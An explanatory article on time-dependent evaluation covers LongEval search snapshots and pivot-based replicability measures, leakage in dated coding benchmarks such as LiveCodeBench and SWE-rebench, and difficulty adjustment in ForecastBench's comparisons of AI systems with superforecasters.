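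In LongEval, an annual evaluation exercise that began in 2023, research teams submit search systems, and the organisers score them on dated snapshots of a real collection. The systems stay the same from one snapshot to the next, so any change in their scores must come from the queries, the documents or the judgments.

### Monthly snapshots of Qwant

*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, whose web task used data from Qwant, a French search engine. The training data ran from June 2022 to February 2023 and contained 19 million documents and 119,341 queries. The test data were six monthly snapshots, from March to August 2023, with 14 million documents and 63,416 queries. Each team trained its system on the training data only and then ran it on every test snapshot. Nineteen teams submitted 45 runs to the web task, where a run is one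 system's ranked results, and 23 to a new task on scientific papers.

The relevance judgments come from a model that estimates each page's usefulness from users' clicks. *Evaluating Temporal Persistence Using Replicability Measures* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2023) reports that queries in the June 2022 data had an average of 14 judged pages each, of which only about one was highly relevant. A query's score can therefore depend on where the system ranks a single page.

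The further apart two months are, the fewer documents they share. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections*, a later paper by the same researchers (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024), gives counts for 2022. Between June and July, the collection gained 41,000 pages and lost 18,000, and another 197,000 changed in length. By September it had lost a further 559,000, more than a third of the July total.

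The number of changed pages was a poor guide to the effect on search results. The researchers compared BM25's top 100 results for the same queries in different months, using an overlap measure that equals 1 for identical rankings. BM25 is a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The overlap with June was 0.594 in July and 0.603 in September, so the loss of half a million pages did not reduce the overlap further.

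### Falling scores, similar rankings

LongEval scores systems by nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top. The evaluator divides each document's relevance grade by log₂(i + 1), where i is its rank, and adds up the results. Dividing this sum by the sum for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. If a query has only one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.33 when it comes seventh. nDCG@10 counts only the first ten results. New relevance judgments can change both the system's sum and the best possible sum.

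The table gives nDCG@10 in 2023 for three of the strongest runs and for BM25. Team RACOON's run uses a language model to add related terms to each query, and it uses relevance judgments from earlier months. The qrel-boost baseline moves up documents that were relevant to the same query in the past. Team RISE's run also expands queries with a language model and matches them against page titles and web addresses.

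| Run | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACOON, run 1 | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| qrel-boost | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |

Almost half of the systems improved from March to May, but all except one got worse from March to August. That one started with a score of only 0.034.

The order of the systems changed much less. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.930 between March and May and 0.893 between March and August, so only about 5% of pairs had switched places by August. But τ gives a switch at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top. The three strong runs in the table had reversed their March order by August, so someone who chose the best of them in March would have ended up with the weakest.

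Rankings were less stable on the scientific papers, where τ between late 2024 and January 2025 was only 0.500. One version of BM25 that searched the full text of papers rose from 0.102 to 0.292, while the two runs that led in 2024, both at 0.161, rose to about 0.22. The earlier test used 99 queries and the later one used 492 different ones, so chance and the new queries probably explain some of the change in rankings.

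### Measuring against a pivot

BM25's score fell 10% between March and August 2023, although its formula did not change. The RISE run's 22% fall over the same months is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024) compare each system with a pivot, a reference system that is run unchanged in every period. They treat the later snapshot as an attempt to replicate the earlier experiment, and measure how much of each system's advantage over the pivot remains.

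Write M for the system's average score in the earlier period and P for the pivot's, with a prime marking the later period. The three measures are:

Relative change = (M − M′) / M

Change in relative improvement = (M − P)/P − (M′ − P′)/P′

Effect ratio = (M′ − P′) / (M − P)

A positive relative change means the raw score fell. A positive change in relative improvement means the system's percentage advantage over the pivot shrank. An effect ratio of 1 means the advantage in points stayed the same, and 0 means it vanished. Papers use different names for these measures. Cancellieri and colleagues, for instance, use "relative improvement" for what this section calls relative change.

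Their example compares BM25 with monoT5, a language model that reorders BM25's results. From June to September 2022, monoT5's nDCG rose from 0.295 to 0.311, a relative change of (0.295 − 0.311)/0.295 = −0.054, or an improvement of about 5%. BM25 rose from 0.269 to 0.306 over the same period. MonoT5's advantage over BM25 therefore fell from 0.026 in June, or 9.7% of BM25's score, to 0.005 in September, or 1.6%. The change in relative improvement was +0.080, and the effect ratio was 0.005/0.026 = 0.19, meaning that monoT5 kept about a fifth of its advantage.

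These differences are not statistically significant. Only 124 queries appear in all three of the 2022 collections, which have 753, 860 and 910 queries. If the gap between two systems typically varies by 0.2 from query to query, the average gap over 124 queries has a margin of error of 0.035, which is larger than monoT5's advantage in June. The example shows how the measures work but is weak evidence that monoT5 aged badly.

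In the 2025 data, almost half of the systems improved in raw score over the short gap from March to May, but only three gained on the pivot, BM25, which itself rose from 0.282 to 0.293. By August, the effect ratio was 0.63 for the RISE run, 0.48 for qrel-boost and 0.44 for RACOON's run. Qrel-boost and RACOON's run rely on past judgments. The training data stopped in February, so those judgments were six months old by August, which may explain why these two systems lost more of their advantage.

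The effect ratio is unstable when the system and the pivot start with similar scores. One run that began almost level with BM25 and ended well below it had an effect ratio of 24. The ratio's meaning also reverses when a system starts below the pivot, so a value between 0 and 1 means the system is catching up. An evaluator should therefore always report the four scores along with the ratio.

The choice of pivot can also change which queries are compared. BM25, the pivot here, returned no results for up to 73 queries, and the organisers removed these before comparing the other systems with it. This raised one run's score for May from 0.199 to 0.220. If other systems perform differently on the removed queries than on the rest, the comparison no longer represents the searches people made.

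### When the pivot reacts differently

The method assumes that a change in the collection affects the pivot and the system alike, but "alike" means something different for each of the two pivot measures. The change in relative improvement is zero if both scores change by the same factor, while the effect ratio is 1 if both scores rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose a system scores 0.4 and its pivot scores 0.2, and then both scores halve. The system still scores twice as much as the pivot, so the change in relative improvement is zero, but the effect ratio is 0.5.

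The score of monoT5 did not rise as much as BM25's, whether measured in percent or in points. It was 0.311, but would have been 0.336 with the same percentage increase and 0.332 with the same point increase.

LongEval directly tests the assumption because its systems don't change. If the collection affected them all alike, every effect ratio would be close to 1, and every change in relative improvement close to 0, apart from chance. Over the five months to August 2023, the three strong runs were far from both. Their shrinking advantage helps a buyer judge how well each system suits the newer collection, but it doesn't mean the systems themselves got worse. If a team had also updated its system in the meantime, the pivot alone could not separate the effect of the update from that of the collection. The team would also need to run a frozen copy on the new snapshot.

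BM25 is most suitable as a pivot for systems built on top of it. MonoT5 only reorders documents that BM25 has found, so when BM25 misses a relevant document, both systems miss it. Dense retrieval systems convert queries and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so they can match a document that shares no words with the query. If documents start using new names for the same things, a keyword pivot's results may worsen more than a dense system's.

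*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) tested search systems on 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. It ran the same questions on copies of ten code repositories from October 2024 and October 2025, and a language model judged separately which documents in each copy were relevant. On a variant of nDCG that also rewards covering different facts, BM25's score fell 18%, from 0.228 to 0.187. The score of Qwen3 8B, a dense system, fell less than 5%, from 0.503 to 0.480.

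Qwen3's advantage over BM25 grew from 121% to 157%, even though Qwen3's own score fell slightly. Its advantage over Stella 400M, a smaller dense system whose score barely changed (0.386 and 0.388), shrank from 30% to 24%. Qwen3 therefore appears to improve or decline depending on which system is used as the pivot.

A keyword pivot doesn't always fail this way. In the 2026 edition of LongEval, a CLEF lab focused on scholarly search, BM25's score fell by 48% between the spring and autumn of 2025, and a dense Qwen3 baseline's fell by 45% (Wu and Yang, 2026, *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*). However, *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab on Longitudinal Evaluation* (Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which neural systems were not always very sensitive to changes in the collection.

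Keller and colleagues used only BM25 as a pivot and leave open how to choose one. They mention one criterion from earlier research, that a good pivot should produce the same ranking of the other systems in different environments. Until there is a better rule, an evaluator can use two pivots that work in different ways, such as a keyword system and a dense one. If a system gains against one pivot and loses against the other, as Qwen3 does, the evaluator should report both results without choosing between them.

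### Shared queries and standardised scores

An evaluator can also compare periods using only the queries that occur in both. This removes the effect of new queries, but in the 2022 data it discards about five-sixths of the June queries and a larger share of the September ones. The remaining queries are ones people keep asking, so they provide little evidence of how a system handles new interests. Many of the discarded queries differ from earlier ones only in spelling or word order, and matching these variants would keep some of them. Even an identical query has different documents and judgments in each period, so restricting the queries holds constant only one of the three things that change.

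Score standardisation uses all the queries. For each query, the LongEval organisers rescale a system's score according to how all the participating systems did, then average the results, so a query that is hard for every system doesn't count against any one of them. Forecasting tournaments similarly estimate a question's difficulty from many participants who answer overlapping sets of questions.

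On the scientific papers, standardising the scores raised the agreement between the two rankings from a τ of 0.500 to 0.587. On the web data, the qrel-boost baseline lost 29% of its raw score and half of its advantage over BM25 between March and August, but it had the highest standardised score in August, and Cancellieri and colleagues single it out for its stability. Most of the other systems had also lost more than BM25 did, so qrel-boost kept its place among them. Both kinds of measure are correct, but the pivot measures compare a system with BM25, while the standardised scores compare it with the whole group of systems.

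Standardising hides any decline that all the systems share, which may be what users care about most. It also makes each score depend on which systems take part, so a system's score can improve when weak competitors join. The scale can also be misleading. In the 2024 scientific task, a run with an nDCG@10 of 0.000 had a standardised score of 0.698, while the leading runs had 0.864. This is probably because many runs found nothing relevant for many queries and the method counts ties in a system's favour.

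| Method | What it holds fixed | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Shared queries | The wording of the queries | Queries that occur in only one period |
| Pivot | The reference system | Changes that affect the system and the pivot alike |
| Standardised scores | The group of competing systems | Changes shared by the whole group, and most of the size of the gaps |

### Agents that search

An agent that answers questions by searching has the same problem, with the added difficulty that a wrong answer may come from either the search or the model's use of the results. One remedy is to give every agent the same saved documents. The 2026 edition of LongEval included a task on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from retrieved documents. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (Yang and Wu, 2026) describes the task's test set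 of 47 questions, each with ten documents chosen by the organisers. Systems could use only these documents, so a change in the collection could not affect their scores.

When the documents are fixed, differences between systems come from how they select evidence and write answers. The ranking also depends on the grader. Yang and Wu tested ten versions of their system. The organisers' evaluation, which used reference answers and lists of key facts, favoured a version that chose sentences with a small neural model, while a language-model judge gave its highest average score to a simpler version without that step. A fixed set of ten documents removes most of the searching, so this test doesn't measure whether an agent would have found the documents by itself.

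When a collection changes, the effect on scores depends on whether the added documents are relevant to the queries. For the training queries in the spring 2025 snapshot, Wu and Yang found that every relevant paper with a known date had appeared before March. Papers added during the spring could therefore only push the relevant ones down the rankings. If this also holds for the later snapshots, it would help explain why an unchanged BM25 lost almost half its score over the year.

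Wu and Yang's best system, which searched the full text of papers and took publication dates into account, lost less. Its score fell 37%, from 0.285 to 0.180, while its advantage over BM25 grew from 6% to 29%. They ran no significance tests, and using dates was unreliable. In their development tests, adding dates to the same kind of full-text search cut its score from 0.330 to 0.009, which they attribute to poor calibration.

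In the LangChain test, much of the material that answered the questions moved to other projects instead of being crowded out. LangChain's own repository shrank by two-thirds in a year, and its share of the relevant documents fell from 51% to 25%. Kuissi and colleagues had broken the answers into 640 key facts, and the 2025 copy of the collection still supported all but one. For one question about an import error, the relevant documents were almost all in LangChain at first but were later spread over six repositories. The researchers tested retrieval systems, not agents, but an agent told to search only LangChain's repository would have lost many of its sources, while one that searched all ten repositories could still have found nearly everything.

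An evaluator grading with a list of correct documents from 2024 would miss relevant ones that had moved to another project by 2025. Kuissi and colleagues avoided this by keeping the key facts fixed and judging the documents again. The systems' rankings agreed well between the two years on most measures, with a τ of 0.978 for the share of relevant documents found in the first 50 results and 0.846 for the variant of nDCG. Agreement was weaker, at 0.692, for how many of the key facts the first 20 results covered. This measure may be the most relevant for an agent that has to write a complete answer.

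Saved documents make a comparison repeatable, but they gradually stop resembling what users search, so an evaluator can also test on the live web, which is more realistic. Because last month's live test can't be run again, the evaluator can add a pivot agent that uses the same search service. Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly from saved documents in both months, but its score on the live web falls from 60% to 50%. If the pivot agent's live score falls from 55% to 46%, the web or the search service has probably become harder for both agents. If the pivot agent's score stays at 55%, the problem is specific to the first agent, and the evaluator might check whether some sites have started to block its browser.

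## Coding benchmarks with new problems each month: harder tasks or leaked answers

A coding problem and its correct answer stay the same after publication, but a model may have been trained on both before the test. Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If that text includes a benchmark's problems and solutions, the model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Researchers call this leakage, or contamination.

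LiveCodeBench and SWE-rebench deal with leakage by adding new problems and recording when each one first appeared. An evaluator can then score a model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff. Some models score much lower on these newer problems than on older ones. This may be because the answers to the older problems had leaked, or because the newer problems are harder.

### How the dated benchmarks work

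For *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Jain, Han and colleagues collected problems from contests on three programming websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. By May 2024 they had 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023. They used the websites' own ratings to label 182 problems easy, 206 medium and 123 hard. A model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass every test. If a developer hasn't published a model's training cutoff, the evaluator uses the model's release date instead.

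*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated system that collects coding tasks for agents from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, that a programmer has since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix. The system keeps a task only if at least one test fails on the old code and all such tests pass after the programmer's fix. It produced 21,336 tasks from about 450,000 proposed code changes, and the first benchmark used 294 of those tasks. Every model runs five times on each task in the same simple harness. By June 2026, the leaderboard's collection had grown to 860 tasks in monthly batches (Andriushchenko, 2026, *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*).

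SWE-bench Verified contains similar tasks but does not add new ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a different benchmark. By 1 September 2026 the top score had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The tasks are all older than the leading models, so an evaluator has no newer tasks for checking how much of that score comes from recall.

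A benchmark with dated problems can also leak into training data once its updates stop. The sixth version of LiveCodeBench ends in April 2025. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still uses it, with a recent window to reduce overlap with training data. For a model with a training cutoff after April 2025, even the most recent window may have leaked.

### The first breaks at training cutoffs

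Jain and colleagues found that some models scored much lower on newer LeetCode problems. One of DeepSeek's coding models solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month of its release. GPT-4o's score dropped on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matched its published training cutoff. Codestral, a coding model, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

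Harder problems probably don't explain these drops. The drops came at different dates for different models, and GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop in any month. The share of hard problems also changed little, from 22% for problems from May to August 2023 to 25% for later ones. On AtCoder problems, scores were fairly stable for all models, which suggests that the leaked answers came mainly from LeetCode.

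In an earlier study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) looked for leakage by using how often problems were mentioned on GitHub. If a model has learned solutions from the web, it should do better on problems that are mentioned often, but only on those published before its cutoff. They tested GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They then used each problem's difficulty rating and the logarithm of its GitHub mention count in a regression to predict the share of tests that GPT-4's programs passed.

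For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the log of a problem's GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5% (95% confidence interval 3.9% to 5.1%). The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. For later problems, the estimate was 0.0% (−1.4% to 1.4%). This is good evidence that some solutions had leaked, but it doesn't show how many points they added to GPT-4's score. Newer problems also had less time to spread on GitHub, so a mention may not mean the same thing in both periods.

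### Subtracting the change in difficulty

An evaluator can estimate the points lost with difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose two models attempt the same problems, some from an older window and some from a newer one. Model A's training cutoff falls between the two windows, so only the older problems can have leaked into its training data. Model B's cutoff is later than both windows.

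| Model | Older window | Newer window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cutoff between the windows) | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| B (cutoff after both windows) | 62% | 55% | −7 points |
| Difference | | | −13 points |

B may have seen the answers to the problems in both windows. If leakage raised its score equally in each, its 7-point drop comes from harder problems. If the harder problems lowered A's score by the same amount, they account for 7 points of A's 20-point drop, and the loss of leaked answers accounts for the other 13.

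B may have gained more from leaked answers on the older problems, because their solutions have had longer to spread on the web. Suppose leakage adds 10 points to B's score on the older window and 4 on the newer one. Then the decline in leakage accounts for 6 points of B's 7-point drop, and harder problems account for 1. The decline in leakage then accounts for 19 points of A's drop instead of 13.

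Difficulty may also affect the models by different amounts. If B had fallen from 90% to 83%, the subtraction would still give 7 points, but B's odds of success would have dropped by 46%. The same proportional drop in A's odds would take it from 60% to 45%, leaving only 5 points to attribute to leakage. Comparing models with similar scores on the older window is therefore safer. Even then, leakage may change how much difficulty affects scores. In the Codeforces data, one more unit of difficulty cut GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 92% before the cutoff and by 80% after it.

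Published cutoffs can be wrong or incomplete. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. If A has seen some of the newer problems, its 40% is too high and the 13-point estimate of leakage is too low. The estimate is also too low if B has not seen the newer problems, because part of B's own drop then comes from losing the benefit of leaked answers.

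A model released before both windows is often a better choice for B, because its training data can't contain problems from either window. But older models tend to be weaker, and if a model solves few problems in the first window, its score can't drop much in the second.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Badertdinov and colleagues tested each model on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025 and on others from March and April. Four of the models came out in 2024, and all four scored slightly higher on the later tasks, by an average of 1.9 points. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, a change about 6 points worse than the older models' average.

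GPT-4.1's fall between the January and spring tasks could be a sign that January answers had leaked, but it could easily be chance. The published percentages fit 117 tasks in the January set and 105 in the spring set, which gives the fall a margin of error of about 10 points. Several other models released after January showed almost no change. It is clearer that the spring tasks were not noticeably harder than the January ones.

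*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares GPT-4o's results in four programming languages. The model's Java score fell from 52.0% on tasks from before its cutoff to 32.8% on later ones, and its Scala score fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, were low and changed little. This pattern fits leakage, because the model would have had fewer solutions to learn from in the rarer languages. However, the OCaml and Haskell scores were already so low that they might not have fallen much even if the problems had become harder.

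A more direct test is to reword the problems without changing their solutions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithms still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but they showed no clear drop on the reworded versions. If the newer problems had needed harder algorithms, the drop should have remained. The result therefore favours leakage, unless the rewriting made the older problems harder to understand.

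Zhang and colleagues also warn that a steady score does not rule out leakage. They chose 40 scientific papers known to be in OLMo 2's public training data. For each paper, they produced a fill-in-the-blank question and a reasoning question, then estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions. A question can therefore trigger little recall even when the model has trained on its source.

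Tasks can also become easier. In the same study, eight models answered 1,643 reasoning questions based on papers spanning 26 months and scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones. Easier new questions can hide leakage from an evaluator who looks only for a drop in scores after the cutoff.

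Leakage doesn't explain every change in LiveCodeBench scores. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that a model's latest monthly score predicted the next one better than its average over all earlier months did, even when they used only months after the model's training cutoff. The problems must therefore have kept changing in ways that affected scores.

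### Scores from different windows

Two leaderboard entries may come from different time windows, in which case the model with the higher score may not be the better one. The table shows eight models that SWE-rebench tested on tasks from both January and February 2026. The January scores come from AI-Radar (2026) and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, and the February scores come from the SWE-rebench leaderboard (SWE-rebench, 2026).

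| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | +17.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

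All eight scores rose, by an average of 16 points. The tasks were new, but the maintainers also changed the method that month. They removed worked demonstrations from the prompt and dropped the limit of 80 steps per task. For some tasks, they began telling the agent the names of functions that the tests would call. The scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43.8% on the January tasks and has no score for February. Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 44.7% on the February tasks. Although these scores are nearly equal, Opus 4.5 would have scored about 60% in February with an average gain. That estimate is rough because gains varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, led GLM-5 by 5 points in January and trailed it by almost 3 in February.

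The maintainers rank models on tasks from the same period. Readers can change the dates, and a model that has not run on the whole period drops to the bottom of the table without a score. Results appear in red if the period includes tasks from before the model's release. Jain and colleagues similarly compared all their models on problems from September 2023 onwards, to exclude the LeetCode problems that had probably leaked to DeepSeek's models.

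Comparing models over a common window requires the maintainers to run existing models on each new batch of tasks. SWE-rebench does this for current models but regularly retires older ones, which can then no longer link results from early months to those from later months. With enough overlap between models and tasks, an evaluator could also estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty together.

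Difficulty labels let evaluators standardise scores to one mix of easy and hard problems, but the labels are imprecise. LiveCodeBench takes its ratings from three websites with different scales, and newer problems may be harder than older ones with the same label. SWE-rebench uses a language model to predict whether a task would take a programmer more than an hour. The model was right for 81% of the tasks in a validation set, but always predicting "no" would have been right for 76%.

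### The cost of small monthly samples

Monthly batches are recent but small. SWE-rebench reports a February score of 65.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, with a standard error of 0.66 points, which reflects only the variation between five runs on the same tasks. The model solved 34 of the 57 tasks every time and 17 of them never, so further runs would add little information. A different set of 57 tasks could give a quite different score, and allowing for this makes the margin of error about 12 points.

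Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but small gaps are still unreliable. In January the maintainers wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking "substantially outperforms" Kimi K2.5. The 5.9-point gap amounted to fewer than three tasks, and in February Kimi K2.5 led by 1.1 points. LiveCodeBench's last month, April 2025, has only 12 problems.

Difference-in-differences needs even more data because it combines four scores. Suppose models A and B each attempt every problem once, and their results correlate at 0.5. With 100 problems in each window, the 13-point leakage estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance alone could explain the estimate. With 400 problems in each window, the margin is about 7 points.

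In May 2026 SWE-rebench moved from monthly updates to larger batches. The first batch had 110 tasks from March, April and part of May, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026). The margin of error is a little over a quarter narrower with 110 tasks than with February's 57. But the oldest tasks in such a batch have been public for about two months before the update, so a newly released model is more likely to have seen them.

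## Forecasters scored on different questions

A question about the future has no answer to leak, so forecasting benchmarks avoid the main weakness of dated coding problems. But forecasters often answer different questions, because a model released this month can't forecast events that have already happened. One forecaster may therefore score better than another only because its questions were easier.

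The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024 and have published no more forecasts there since. In July 2026 the institute concluded that the best AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy, although those systems had answered none of the same questions. This conclusion relies on adjusting scores for each question's difficulty.

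### Five hundred questions every two weeks

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, platforms where many people bet on events or estimate their chances. One of these questions is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. For simplicity, the benchmark treats each platform's current probability as a market price.

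Software generates the other half from datasets on armed conflict, economic indicators, share prices, temperatures and Wikipedia pages. A typical dataset question asks whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. Each question has up to eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The overall score gives equal weight to the market and dataset halves.

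There are two main leaderboards. The baseline board tests models without tools or market prices. The tournament board allows any method, and its prompts include a market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. The dispute over parity concerns the tournament board.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gave people and models the same 200 questions, so the first comparison needed no correction. The superforecasters beat the best model by more than chance could plausibly explain (p < 0.001). But newer models have had to answer newer questions. A reanalysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), found that only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved by August 2026, so half of the human score rests on those 57.

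### Why the questions matter so much

Forecasting researchers usually grade a probability with the Brier score. If f is the forecast and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

b = (f − o)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

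p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's error. It is zero when f = p, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest belief. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the question, and is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Even a forecaster who knew every true probability would therefore score about five times worse on coin tosses than on those events.

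ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Perfect forecasts score 100, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 50. A reader pointed out that for a single question the index reduces to 100 × (1 − |f − o|), where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, and that this can reward exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and explained that it doesn't affect the rankings.

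Among good forecasters, scores depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) ran 12 versions of a forecasting agent on 400 ForecastBench questions. The question accounted for 62.2% of the variance in scores and the version of the agent for 2.7%. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) tested a more varied set of seven models on 40 ForecastBench questions. There, the question accounted for 77% of the variance and the model for 3.2%.

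Some dataset questions are almost as hard to predict as coin tosses. Murphy's best agent had an index of 49.6 on share prices, no better than always answering 50%, but 83.0 on Wikipedia questions. Its overall index was about 72 on the 400 questions and about 69 on a wider collection of 23,150 resolved forecasts. The choice of questions alone caused this 3-point difference, which is as large as the gap Kučinskas and colleagues reported in March 2026 between the superforecasters (70.6) and the best AI systems (67.9).

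### Linking forecasters through a third

For dataset questions, ForecastBench separates the forecaster from the question with a two-way fixed-effects model:

bᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here bᵢⱼ is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, αᵢ is the forecaster's effect, γⱼ is the question's difficulty, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. Fitting the model means choosing the effects that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Murphy describes a simple way to fit a model of this kind. The evaluator estimates each question's effect from the scores left after subtracting the forecasters' effects, then estimates each forecaster's effect in the same way, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The adjusted score for one forecast is

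bᵢⱼ − γⱼ + γ̄

where γ̄ is the average difficulty. A bad score on a hard question therefore costs less than the same score on an easy one.

Suppose a group of people answers questions 1 and 2 in 2024, a new model answers questions 3 and 4 in 2026, and an older model answers all four. The table gives their Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
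| People | 0.10 | 0.26 | | | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| New model | | | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

After adjusting for question difficulty, the people are 0.02 ahead of the new model, although the new model's raw average is far better. The people beat the older model by 0.04 on both questions they shared with it, while the new model beat it by only 0.02. In the fitted model, question 2 is 0.14 harder than average and question 3 is 0.10 easier. Subtracting these effects gives the adjusted averages.

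Without the older model, an evaluator couldn't estimate this gap from the data. Raising the estimated difficulty of both 2024 questions and the estimated skill of the people by 0.05 would fit the scores equally well. Shared questions must therefore connect all the forecasters, either directly or through other forecasters. If no shared questions connect two groups, the evaluator can rank forecasters within each group but can't compare the groups.

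Each link in a chain of comparisons adds error. If each link estimates the difference between two forecasters with a standard error of 0.005, a chain of four independent links has a standard error of 0.01 and a margin of error of about 0.02. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a gap of that size between superforecasters, with an adjusted score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5, with 0.101. They noted that the two had no questions in common, so their relative performance was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Linking the same two rounds through several models averages out some of the random error.

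The method doesn't average out an error that all the links share. A model without access to news may forecast worse the further it is past its training cutoff. If the older model in the table scored 0.03 worse on questions 3 and 4 only because its knowledge was out of date, the method would treat those questions as 0.03 harder than they were. The new model would then appear to be 0.02 behind the people when it was really 0.05 behind. ForecastBench limits this bias by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Models' knowledge still ages within that year, which favours newer forecasters.

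The same idea works for tasks that an agent either passes or fails, but the effects can't simply be added, because a success rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. Item response theory, which researchers developed for comparing school students who take overlapping tests, adds them on another scale. In its simplest form, an agent with ability θ passes a task of difficulty d with probability

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

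In a simple item response theory model, an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. If a task becomes one unit harder, an agent that used to pass it 90% of the time drops to 77%, while one that passed it 60% of the time drops to 36%. The model is one way to link the results of coding agents tested in different months. *An IRT forecasting model* extends item response theory to probability forecasts by linking it to the Brier score and similar scoring rules.

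### Using the market's error as difficulty

For market questions on the tournament board, ForecastBench measures difficulty directly. A question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If m is that price and C is the average of (m − o)² over the benchmark's resolved market questions, the adjusted score is

(f − o)² − (m − o)² + C

The market acts as a pivot, like BM25 in the search evaluations, so forecasters from different years can be compared without a chain of models linking them. The comparison assumes the market was equally accurate in both years. If prices were more accurate in 2026 than in 2024, an equally skilled forecaster would have a smaller advantage over them.

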